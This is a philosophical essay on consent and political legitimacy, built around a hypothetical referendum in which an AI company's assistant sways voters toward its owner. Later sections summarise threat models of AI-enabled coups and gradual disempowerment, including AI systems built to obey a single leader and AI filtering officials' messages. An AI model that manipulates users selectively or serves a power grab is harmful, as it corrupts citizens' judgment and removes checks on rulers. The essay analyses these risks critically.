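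A belief can be true even if power produced it. The company's head might really be the best administrator in the country. Concluding that he isn't because his own assistant says he is would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Williams and Rossi both avoid it. On their view, the company's head can still present evidence of his ability for others to examine, but he can't offer the 60% as further evidence. This seriously weakens his claim to rule, because ability alone never gave anyone the right to rule, and the vote was supposed to give him that right.

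### Applying the principle to the referendum

Williams's 2005 wording excludes acceptance produced by "the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". Taken literally, the principle does not seem to apply here. Voters are being asked to justify control of the army and the administration, but an app may have swayed them. Before the vote, the company's head commands no police and cannot punish anyone for voting no.

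Part of the answer is that the referendum also concerns lasting control of the national AI system, so the vote is meant to justify power over what people believe, among other things. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues more generally that private companies already exercise the kind of power that needs public recognition, for example through search engines. Williams's formulation in *Truth and Truthfulness* refers to the "power of the advantaged party" and does not mention coercion, although he goes on to describe some ways of forming beliefs as coercive in themselves. Rossi says that the focus on coercion is misleading. He seems right, since a voter who trusts the assistant's account of its owner is reasoning in a circle whether or not the owner has an army. At a later recall vote even the literal reading would apply, because the company's head would by then control both the soldiers and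 the assistant.

Suppose next that everything the assistant told voters was true. If it gave favourable and unfavourable facts about its owner as it would for any other candidate, a voter who learned exactly how it worked would have no reason to change her mind, and her vote should count. But an assistant can also mislead with true statements. If it had records of forty successes and forty failures in its owner's career and mentioned only the successes, a voter could check every one and still end up with a false picture. The company would know what she had not heard, so her position would be much like that of the readers in Aytac's censorship case.

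*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, and proposes judging AI by whether it does better or worse than that. This standard is reasonable for a campaign leaflet, whose readers know which side printed it, but too lenient for an assistant that people also ask about their medicines and their children's homework, because they are likely to trust it just as much when they ask about its owner.

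Rival assistants would help. Williams says that doubts about a ruling story often start with an outside influence, which a competitor's product could provide. If a voter hears the best case against the company's head from a rival assistant and still votes yes, she has a reason for her vote that does not depend on the word of the company's own assistant. But this is true only of voters who consult a rival, and in the referendum most citizens use the same product.

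Competitors may also have interests in common. The heads of other AI companies, for example, might like the precedent of letting the head of an AI company run the country. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises a similar worry that, when both sides of a contest have the most capable systems, the companies that build and control those systems could gain leverage whichever side wins. It also acknowledges that AI persuasion could spread power out instead.

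Voters who hear conflicting claims need a way to decide between them. Miranda Fricker, in a 2025 foreword to *Truth and Truthfulness*, argues that the algorithms that now control attention and information are eroding the plain facts people must share before they can properly disagree. If a voter hears from one assistant that the company's hospital contracts saved money and from another that they lost money, she can work out which is right only if there are financial accounts she can look up and auditors whom neither company pays.

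## The view that what people would accept can stand in for what they do accept

Auditors can establish whether the hospital contracts saved money, but not how a voter would have chosen if she had known this all along. Some philosophers think the choice she would have made under those better conditions, her hypothetical consent, is the one that matters. Their view is attractive when an AI assistant may have corrupted the real vote, because nobody can bribe, frighten or mislead people into an agreement they never actually make. Williams and Rossi reject the company head's evidence of consent without offering a substitute, which hypothetical consent is meant to provide.

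### Four imagined agreements

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant denied that any people had ever signed a founding contract or needed to. He called the contract an idea of reason that obliges lawmakers to make only laws a whole people could have agreed to. A law that creates a hereditary ruling class fails this test, as does a war levy that burdens some landowners and exempts others of the same class. A war tax that falls proportionately on everyone meets it, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. Kant adds that a law that meets the test is just even if the people would probably refuse it now.

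This makes the test strict about equal treatment and lenient about almost everything else. But Kant limited the test to rights. He called a kindly government that decides how its subjects ought to be happy the greatest conceivable despotism, so a ruler can't cite him to defend governing people for their own good.

The American philosopher John Rawls asked what people would choose, a stricter test than what they could choose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined them choosing principles for their society from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, talents and idea of a good life. The veil stops them from rigging the principles in their own favour. Each wants as large a share as possible of things that are useful whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities and income.

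T. M. Scanlon assumes that the people making the agreement know who they are and want terms others can accept. An act is wrong, on his account, if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". One person's serious objection can therefore defeat a rule that most people like.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distrusted theorists who work out the answer alone. He held that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that excludes nobody, gives all an equal chance to speak and lets only the better argument prevail. Trejo-Mathys, in *Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Authority and Legitimacy*, argues that Habermas's view undermines the claim that those who know best should rule, because it denies that anybody has superior knowledge of what is politically right. Habermas's conditions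 come closest to describing what goes wrong in the referendum case, where half the voters discussed the question in a forum run by one side's owner. Real discussions can approach these conditions, and some researchers now use AI to mediate such discussions.

All four philosophers were testing laws, principles or rules, not choosing a person for a job. Rawls's parties don't know who they are, so they could hardly elect the company's head, but they could judge the office he wants. Any of them might turn out to be a citizen with no way of removing him, so they would probably refuse to give anyone lasting control of both the army and the national AI system. Their answer would be the same whether he had won 60% or 95% of the vote.

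### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, illustrates the point with a man who weeds a garden uninvited and then demands $25, arguing that the owner would have agreed to pay it. Even if the owner would have agreed, the man has no right to the money.

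Dworkin also thought the imagined agreement added nothing to the justification. Enoch (2017) sets out this argument in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. Suppose a state is legitimate because rational citizens would consent to it. They would have some reason for consenting, for example that life without a state would be violent and insecure. But then the state is legitimate because it prevents violence and insecurity, and the consent plays no part in the explanation.

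Stark accepts that only actual consent can license force, but replies that Rawls never meant imagined consent to do that. He meant it to show which principles are justified. To explain why citizens must comply, he relied on a separate argument that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. Stark also denies that the imagined agreement adds nothing to the justification. On her reading of Rawls, the fact that people would choose the principles under fair conditions is what makes them just, much as the winner of a fair lottery deserves the prize only because of how the draw went.

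Stark calls a principle legitimate when it is justified, but her defence works by conceding that justified principles alone don't entitle a state to coerce anybody, and a ruler needs that entitlement most. The company's head could use her argument to support a good constitution, but not to claim the right to command an army under it.

### The patient and the salt

Enoch tries to show that hypothetical consent can sometimes justify an action as actual consent would. He describes unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. One would agree if she were awake, while another, a Christian Scientist, would refuse because of her faith. They have equally good reasons to go on living, yet a doctor should surely hesitate more before treating the second. A third patient would also refuse, but only because of a fear of needles he wishes he didn't have, and Enoch thinks the doctor may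 treat him.

The woman's faith is part of who she is, while the man regards his fear as an intrusion. Overriding her refusal would be an attack on her self. The doctor doesn't need to share her religion, or even know which religion it is, to have a reason to respect her commitment. Enoch's answer to the charge of idleness is that many different commitments could lie behind a refusal, and what they share, from the doctor's side, is that the patient would refuse.

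Enoch argues that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. Imaginary water is useless, for example, because people want water to relieve thirst. He argues that consent matters partly because it protects people from having to live against their deepest commitments, and hypothetical consent can offer some of that protection. But consent also matters because some decisions are a person's own to make. If Enoch asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for his health, the fact that he would agree with her if he thought harder doesn't justify her refusal.

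Enoch concludes that politics is largely about who has the last word, and that hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority are therefore "hopeless". A dictatorship that suited everyone's deepest commitments but gave them no say would still be a dictatorship. This seems right, and it means a ruler could not skip the vote because he knows how it would go, just as a candidate who leads every poll by thirty points still has to wait for the election.

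### Estlund on refusals that don't count

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) gives a different argument for authority without actual consent. Everyone agrees that some consent is void. If someone borrows a car without mentioning that he has no driving licence, the owner's permission is arguably void, but hiding a plan to retune the radio might not matter. Traditional consent theory sets no such standards for refusal, so any refusal, for any reason, blocks authority. Estlund sees no good reason to treat consent and refusal differently.

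Estlund imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says so that they can help the injured. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse. If refusing still freed him from her authority, he would escape a duty because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund says the refusal is void and Joe is under her authority as if he had agreed. Joe must therefore obey even when she makes a modest mistake, such as sending him for bandages when he rightly thinks drinking water should come first. Estlund calls this normative consent, and thinks it binds people whom nobody asked.

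Estlund admits that many wrongful refusals count. Sex is forbidden without actual consent, however wrong the refusal. A man who has often borrowed his friend's car behaves badly if he won't lend his own for a trip to the cinema, but the friend still may not take it. Estlund doesn't know exactly which wrongful refusals count and which don't. One difference he points to is that voiding Joe's refusal only gives Joe a duty to obey, and doesn't permit anyone to do anything to him. States do things to people, such as arresting them, so a government would need a further argument to rely on normative consent.

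Critics doubt that the theory can establish even a duty to obey the law. Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, asks where the duty to consent comes from. If it comes from an existing duty to obey, consent adds nothing. If it comes from something broader, such as a duty to help others, obeying this particular government is only one of many ways to fulfil it. Edmundson (2011) calls the underlying difficulty "the problem of massive nonconsent" and argues that consent theories, including normative consent, have too few of consent's virtues to justify political obligation.

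Frank's objection matters little in the aeroplane case, where only one trained person is giving orders, but it is much more serious for the company's head. He might tell the 40% who voted no that they were wrong to refuse, because somebody has to manage dangerous technology and he does it best. Citizens may have a duty to see that somebody manages it, but that duty doesn't make it wrong to prefer an elected ministry. If he could void their refusal by declaring it wrongful, he would not have needed a referendum.

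### Correcting a voter

Hypothetical consent could have a more limited use as a check on an actual vote. The car owner's permission is suspect because she would have refused if she had known about the licence. Similarly, evidence that voters would have voted no if they had known some important fact is a reason to doubt their consent. This check still requires someone to decide which of the voters' beliefs to correct.

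False beliefs are the easiest to correct. If the assistant told a voter that the company's hospital contracts saved money when they had lost money, the imagined voter should know the truth. Omissions are harder, because the voter might have heard any number of other facts, and whoever selects them can lead her to either answer. Correcting her reasoning requires a standard of good reasoning, and it takes the imagined voter further from the woman who cast the ballot. Someone must also choose who counts among the imagined people. Kant gave no vote to women, domestic servants, shop assistants or barbers, but held that they must obey laws that other people could have agreed to.

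The assistant's influence is hardest to remove when it has shaped a person's values. Suppose the same voter also thinks that ordinary people should leave government to those who are good at it, and that she came to think so over ten years of using the assistant. She learns the truth about the contracts and still votes yes. Enoch's distinction between deep and shallow commitments doesn't help, because it depends on how far a person identifies with a commitment, not how she acquired it, and she is as attached to this belief as the Christian Scientist is to her faith. To remove the assistant's influence, somebody would have to imagine her life without it. In that life she would have learned her politics from a newspaper, a union or a church, and the result would depend on which one they picked.

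### Asking an AI to work it out

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed giving this whole task to a machine. He was considering what goal the builders of a superintelligent AI should give it, not how to justify a ruler, and he thought the builders had no right to impose their own morality on everyone else. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agree.

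In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing among Fred's real wishes.

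This goes further than correcting facts because it also uses Fred's own hopes about what kind of person to be. It might protect a manipulated voter who strongly wishes not to be duped, since the AI could discount any belief she holds only because someone duped her. But that wish might not last through ten years with the assistant, and neither might the shared values in Greene and Cozzaglio's test.

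The procedure also involves choices that have nothing to do with facts. Yudkowsky says that in measuring agreement, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Under that rule, the company's head could lose the referendum with the same 60% that won it for him. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the result. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else, and hopes the AI would replace their first version of the procedure with one that people would prefer. He concedes that different reasonable first versions might lead to different final ones.

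Yudkowsky also warns against letting people do this to one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky says AI calls for different precautions, so a politician's AI would seem to need both sets.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary edited by Yudkowsky, recommends the plan only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals.

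### Simulated citizens

Nobody has built such a machine, but researchers have used language models to answer opinion surveys in place of people, a method they call silicon sampling. They give the model a description of a person, with details such as age, region and party, and ask how that person would reply. In an influential test published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues based the descriptions on real survey respondents so they could compare the model's answers with those of actual people.

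*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews later research. Simulated answers come close to the real spread of public opinion on many questions. They are least accurate on socially sensitive ones, where models tend to give the answer that sounds respectable. One comparison found that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, overstated the hostility between American parties and between racial groups about sevenfold, apparently because it responded to a short description of a person with a stereotype. Newer models may do better, but a referendum on a powerful man is the sort of subject where people's private answers may differ from the respectable one.

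Other recent work raises doubts about whether the method captures individual attitudes at all. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using the European Social Survey, which covers many countries. On this finding, a simulated Portuguese nurse gives the answer the model associates with Portugal. Evidence on the method is also thin in many places. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which tried the method on a national survey in Singapore, identified only one earlier study devoted to opinion there.

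Results also depend on technique. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that describing the target group to a model narrows the gap between the model's answers and real opinion but can't close it, and that small changes in how researchers ask a question can change the answer. Researchers can ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, or read off the probabilities it assigns to the options internally. The paper measures how often the two methods disagree about which option is the most popular, a disagreement that would change the winner of a yes-or-no referendum.

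Better models may remove these errors. But a model that predicted every citizen's vote perfectly would also reproduce the assistant's influence on those votes. To find out how citizens would vote without that influence, the model's operators would have to simulate citizens with corrected beliefs. They would have nothing to compare the simulated votes with, because no fully informed electorate has ever voted. Researchers could tell that GPT-3.5 exaggerated hostility only because real people had answered the same questions.

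Investigators could test part of the prediction by giving a random sample of citizens independent information and time to argue, then checking whether they vote as the model predicted. If that works, though, everyone could get the same information before a real vote.

Simulation can also help a manipulator. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which proposes a way to make simulated respondents more varied and reliable, warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale or could pass off synthetic opinion as real. The company in the referendum case would be well placed to do both, because its assistant has talked to half the voters and records of those conversations would help it imitate them.

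### The simulated referendum

The company's head might answer his critics by announcing that the company has simulated every citizen with full information, and that 65% of them would vote yes. This answer is circular in the way Williams's villagers discovered, because his company built the simulator, chose what counts as full information and decided which results to publish. If a rival announced 45%, voters would have no way to choose between the two figures.

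Independent builders might remove the circularity by choosing the method before anybody saw a result, publishing it, and testing it on past votes that the company's side had lost. Their prediction still would not give the company's head a right to rule, because predicting that people would consent is not an act of consent, just as the gardener's guess about the $25 was not. No emergency justifies relying on a prediction either. Doctors turn to imagined consent when a patient is unconscious, but these citizens are awake. If they would vote yes once well informed, the company's head can inform them and ask again.

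A credible prediction that informed citizens would vote no is more useful, because it is a good reason to hold the vote again under better conditions. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that his AI should be slow to act on a predicted yes and listen carefully for a no, although later in the same essay he doubted whether to build this rule in from the start. The rule makes sense in the referendum because if the simulator wrongly predicts a no, the country holds one unnecessary vote, but if people rely on a mistaken yes, they may hand over the army and the AI system to someone they can't remove.

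## Staying put as consent, and the sceptics who say consent never grounded power

Few governments have asked their citizens the kind of question that the company's head asked his. Elections fill offices that already exist, and most people live under a constitution that others adopted before they were born. Consent theorists who want to show that ordinary governments have a right to rule must therefore find consent in something people do anyway, and Locke found it in their staying in the country.

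### Roads, ships and locked rooms

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke treats owning land, taking a lodging for a week and even travelling on the highway as tacit consent. He denies that anyone is born a subject, since a father cannot bind his son by a promise, so each person must choose a government on coming of age. He thinks people overlook this choice because each makes it separately. Someone who has consented only tacitly may give up his land and join another country, or start a new one in some empty part of the world.

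In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume replied that staying can amount to consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so they would deny having chosen anything. And a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot really leave. Hume compares him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't freely accept the captain's authority by staying aboard, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

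Hume also considers princes who forbid their subjects to leave, as the old Muscovites did on pain of death. He thinks a prince would be wise to do this if his country were emptying, and doubts that he would lose everyone's allegiance by it. A follower of Locke can accept that the prince would lose it. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than two and a half million people had left for the West, and it could hardly claim afterwards that the people behind the wall had agreed to stay.

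Locke had imagined a similar sleeper in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, a man carried into a room and locked in with somebody he has longed to see. He wakes, is delighted and stays willingly, although he could not have left. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) defends Locke's political theory on similar grounds. Puryear argues that if acting freely does not require being able to do otherwise, people in liberal democracies generally stay voluntarily, even if leaving would be very hard. He says most philosophers accept that condition.

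If Puryear is right, it matters a great deal whether the passenger likes the ship. That is a sensible test of consent when the captain has no influence over what passengers like, but a poor one for a country whose ruler owns the AI assistant that people have talked to every day for ten years.

### When silence is an answer

Puryear credits the American philosopher A. John Simmons with persuading most of the field to abandon consent by residence. Simmons still accepts that silence can be consent. In an example of his that T. R. Edward retells, someone proposes moving a company's board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections, and the members consent by saying nothing.

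*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists the conditions Simmons sets for a group's silence to count as consent. The members must know that their consent is at issue, how to object, and when the time for objecting ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely bad consequences for the objector. If objectors had to cut off an arm at the elbow, the members' silence would not count as consent.

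Residence usually fails as consent because nobody asks residents to choose. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, contrasts this with Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any man who dislikes the city may take his property and go, and that whoever stays has undertaken to obey. Simmons finds this much more plausible than Locke's version of the argument, since the Athenians were at least offered a choice.

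Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with other acts that can create similar duties. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to anything. Likewise, a resident who benefits from the police may owe something in return out of fairness or gratitude, rather than because of consent. Simmons also denies that ordinary voters consent to the political system, because many vote with little awareness of taking part in it and no intention of consenting to anything. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's joke about a judge who said that the whole kingdom had given its "virtual consent" to the laws. Bentham imagined a sultan of Morocco congratulating his subjects on the same freedom, since their virtual representative, the sultan himself, had made all their laws.

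Simmons concludes that in most modern states consent binds only "the smallest minority" of citizens. By his standard, the company's head has good evidence of consent from the 60%, whom he asked directly, but much less from the 40%. Locke would say that the 40% agreed earlier to go along with majorities, but Simmons denies that residence or ordinary voting shows this. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (2017), Davis reads Locke as holding that people enter political society chiefly by seeking to vote. That would make the 40% members, but it would not remove Locke's limits on what a majority can give away.

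### Beran's reforms

The Australian philosopher Harry Beran tried to defend the idea that continued residence counts as consent. According to Puryear, Beran argued in 1977 that educated adults know that staying in a state when they come of age means accepting membership of it. On this view, they also know that the state is an association whose members must obey its rules. Someone who never draws the obvious conclusion, that staying commits them to obey, may simply be negligent. Simmons doubts that ordinary citizens know all this.

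Puryear takes Beran's side and gives the example of a party whose host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who hears this, loses track of time and is still there at half past ten has consented, whether or not he meant to.

But the host can set that condition only because the house is his. A government that sets conditions for people living in their own homes must already have authority over the territory, and their consent was supposed to be the source of that authority. Beran's later proposals partly answer this. In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), he argued for a right to emigrate and change nationality, and for a right of secession that would let the people of a region leave with their land by majority vote. Minorities within the new state would have the same right. He also proposed a territory for dissenters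 who wanted to belong to no state. Liechtenstein's constitution has let its municipalities vote to begin secession since 2003, but most states offer only emigration, which falls well short of Beran's standard.

### If consent never grounded power

Hume largely agrees with Simmons that governments have almost never rested on consent, though he calls it "surely the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. Even in the Revolution of 1688, which Locke's admirers celebrated, he says a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million. He also thinks Locke's followers have cause and effect backwards. A conquered people obeys at first out of fear, gets used to the ruling family, and finally consents willingly because it believes long possession has given the family a right to the throne. On this account, power regularly produces its own acceptance, even without AI.

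Philosophers who accept this history draw different conclusions from it. Simmons argues that consent is the main way a state could gain a right to rule a particular person. He concludes that most states lack that right over most people, and that most people have no general duty to obey the law as such. They still shouldn't murder or steal, because those acts are wrong whatever the law says.

Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher, gave consent a much smaller role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would act better on the reasons she already has by following that authority's directives than by relying on her own judgment. A driver who can't work out a safe speed for every road does better by obeying the limits. Authority of this kind varies from person to person, so a government may have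 it over most people about the safety of medicines but not over an expert pharmacologist. Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

If Simmons is right, most governments never had their people's consent, so AI can't take it away. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks manipulation would spoil a previously sound system, but it doesn't help the company's head, whose claim to rule is no stronger because other rulers' claims are weak. Simmons's argument also makes the 60% vote more important, since an explicit answer to a direct question is the kind of evidence of consent he found missing elsewhere. AI makes such evidence much easier to collect and to corrupt.

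If citizens would do better on taxes and vaccines by following the instructions of the company head's system, he appears to pass Raz's test for legitimate authority, whatever they believed when they voted. Stone and Mittelstadt reject views of this kind with their example of the friend's finances. Raz had an answer, because he held that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and who governs could well be one of those matters.

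In a 2006 essay, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority meets the test. Citizens can't know that a ruler meets it if their only evidence of his competence comes from his own AI assistant. So a ruler who corrupts the evidence weakens his claim to authority even if authority doesn't depend on consent.

### Silence and terms of service

Suppose the company's head, now in office, also wants the consent of the 40%. He announces that every adult who files no objection within thirty days will count as having consented. AI could help him meet Simmons's conditions better than any earlier state has. The assistant could explain the choice to each citizen in her own language, giving Hume's peasant the same explanation as a lawyer. It could also check that each person has understood, and record any objection without her having to leave home.

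The same assistant could mention the deadline only when she is busy, or describe the objection form as something for people with tax disputes. It could also identify everyone who had objected. If citizens expected objectors to wait longer for loans and permits, many would keep quiet even if he never punished anyone, and he could learn little more from their silence than from the board's under the arm rule.

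Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, proposes defining tacit consent as the absence of active dissent instead of as residence. This avoids Hume's objection that a peasant too poor to leave does not consent by staying, any more than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule. But a ruler whose system decides which posts people see could reduce visible dissent without changing anyone's mind. Simmons's conditions guard against this better because they require that people be able to object easily and safely. However, neither those conditions nor the usual requirement that consent be informed and voluntary addresses who shaped a silent person's opinions.

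A company might argue that it needs none of this because people already agree to its power when they use its service. The objection about the host's house doesn't apply, since the company owns the service, but Stone and Mittelstadt find other problems. People often do not know when an automated system is making a decision about them, and many would not understand how it works even with a good explanation. They may also have no reasonable way to refuse. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to be subject to systems they never validly accepted. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes uses.

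Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives three further reasons why staying on a platform doesn't justify its owner's power. One is that other people's choices can make a person's refusal pointless. In the referendum case, the half of voters who never consulted the assistant would still live under the ruler it helped to elect. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, reports Lazar's similar point in a seminar that people who avoid Twitter still have to live with whatever polarization it causes.

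Lazar's second reason is that staying with one company confers authority on it only if the user could have gone to another that governs acceptably, so somebody still has to work out what acceptable governance is. The badly run company's authority would also depend on the well-run one, which bears the burden of behaving properly. Finally, he objects that an owner who tells users to accept the terms or leave is not treating them as equals, and that they are not governing themselves, however many rival owners offer them the same choice.

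The third reason needs limits, because restaurants also tell customers to take it or leave it, and few people think this oppresses them. Lazar answers that the stakes matter, and that platforms increasingly settle disputes and control access to things people need. His case is therefore strong against a company whose assistant handles most of a country's medical advice, and much weaker against one that makes a chess app.

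The claim that users consent also treats their agreement as covering more than it does. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains that Raz defined consent as behaviour a person undertakes believing it will change what someone else may or must do. Someone who accepts an assistant's terms to get a recipe may believe that she is letting the company store her questions. She has no idea that she might be helping its owner gain command of an army, so on Raz's definition she has not consented to that.

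### When there is nowhere else to go

Locke's emigrant needed somewhere to go. States now claim nearly all habitable land, though someone who hates one government can sometimes still move to a country with a different one. Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance over all the others. Whoever seized power there could then effectively control the rest of the world. Even if Hume's passenger could leave the ship, he would have nowhere to go outside their control. Beran's rights would not help much either, because a region that seceded would still be at the mercy of the same power.

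A dominant company could have a similar effect without conquering anyone. A citizen who voted no might delete her account and emigrate, then find that her new country's hospitals, tax office and schools run on the same system. If she left to escape the system's owner, she is still under his power, even with a freely elected and well-meaning government.

A sceptic can fairly reply that most people were never really able to leave. But rulers who governed badly enough lost doctors, engineers and taxpayers, and that risk restrained them. It would not restrain a world ruler, because people would have nowhere else to go. They could still consent to such a ruler in words, provided they could refuse without penalty, but staying would no longer be evidence of consent.

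### The power to stop cooperating

People who can't leave a ruler can still stop working for him. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that the people he rules supply the rest. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone attacking him. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which describes 198 methods of such resistance.

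Many Germans refused to cooperate in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and the rebel leaders proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused him money. Kapp gave up within days.

The power to resist lets people withdraw their consent when a ruler ignores elections. Lazar thinks it can also help to create authority. He argues that when people could resist without suffering much for it and choose not to, their restraint implies some endorsement. He imagines an online world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes every forbidden act impossible, so people's obedience there shows nothing about what they accept.

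Even when people could resist a ruler, their failure to do so doesn't always show that they consent. Hume describes a usurper whose own officers may all wish for his fall, but who stays safe because none of them knows that the others agree. A ruler who could read or filter his officers' messages would find it easier to keep them from finding out.

Even so, the usurper needs officers. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts, but had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion. Forethought argues that AI could remove this need if it surpassed top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. A head of state could have such systems built to obey him alone. Strikes and disobedience might then fail because machines would do the strikers'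 work, and he could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

A ruler would not have to automate everything first. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Much of the resistance that defeated Kapp came from clerks and bankers, whose work AI can take over without robots. He would depend for longer on electricians, farmers and lorry drivers, who could still do him great damage by striking together. Sharp's methods would therefore weaken gradually.

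Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this power even if nobody attempts a coup. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to respond to citizens, even if elections continue. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Forethought points out that governments often become less accountable when they don't depend on taxing their citizens, and suggests that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

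Norway, though, was a stable democracy before it found a great deal of oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions may hold if they are strong before the money arrives. Citizens might also use their votes, while those still count, to claim a share of what the machines produce. But they would then be relying on the state to keep its promises to people it no longer needed.

The loss also changes a ruler's reasons for wanting approval. Kapp needed the clerks to believe in him, and a ruler in that position has a strong motive to use AI to change people's minds. Once machines do the clerks' work, a ruler can govern without their belief and may not bother to ask for their consent.

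Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies, divide command of it among several officials, and have AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders. These measures would make a coup harder. They would also move the power to refuse from the hundreds of thousands of people who once staffed an army and a civil service to a few officials, a few companies and the AI systems.

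## How rulers and media have manufactured consent, before AI and with it

A ruler who still needs clerks and soldiers has a reason to influence what they believe. Williams's principle would seldom apply if those in power seldom produced the approval they receive. Writers have argued since the 1920s that those in power often do, at first mostly from anecdotes. Economists and political scientists have since measured the effects of controlling information.

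### Pictures in people's heads

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote propaganda leaflets for the US Army during the First World War. *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the first chapter of his book *Public Opinion* (1922), describes an island where English, French and German people lived in 1914. No cable reached the island, and the mail steamer came every sixty days. In mid-September the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for six weeks, during which they had gone on treating one another as friends.

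Lippmann thought the world is too large to see directly, so people act on a picture of it, which he called a pseudo-environment. Their actions still have consequences in the real world. The picture can mislead without containing a lie. When a photographer visited General Joffre, the French commander, somebody noticed that his office had no maps. The public expected a general to have maps, so some were put up for the photograph and taken down afterwards.

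Whoever supplies the pictures can therefore affect what people agree to. Lippmann called this the manufacture of consent. He described it as an old art that democracy was expected to end, but that psychology and modern communications had improved. He thought every official was to some degree a censor, because officials choose what to release. France never published its casualty lists during the First World War, and other governments spread the news of a big battle's losses over long periods so that nobody would grasp the total.

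Schudson (2008) argues in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* that Lippmann wanted expert bodies like the Census Bureau to give elected officials accurate descriptions of the world and to stay out of the decisions. Voters would mainly decide whether to keep the officials. Many scholars remember this remedy as government by experts, which Schudson considers a misreading. In his account, Lippmann thought that everybody is an outsider to most public business, not that voters were stupid.

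The American philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably, and Schudson says the famous debate between them was largely a later invention. But Dewey offered a different remedy in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which was to improve the conditions of public discussion. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker may know best how to mend it. He also expected experts who lost touch with ordinary people to develop interests of their own. His argument is strong for policies whose effects people feel directly, such as those that change hospital waiting times. It helps less with questions such as who should command the army, where voters may feel no effect until it is too late.

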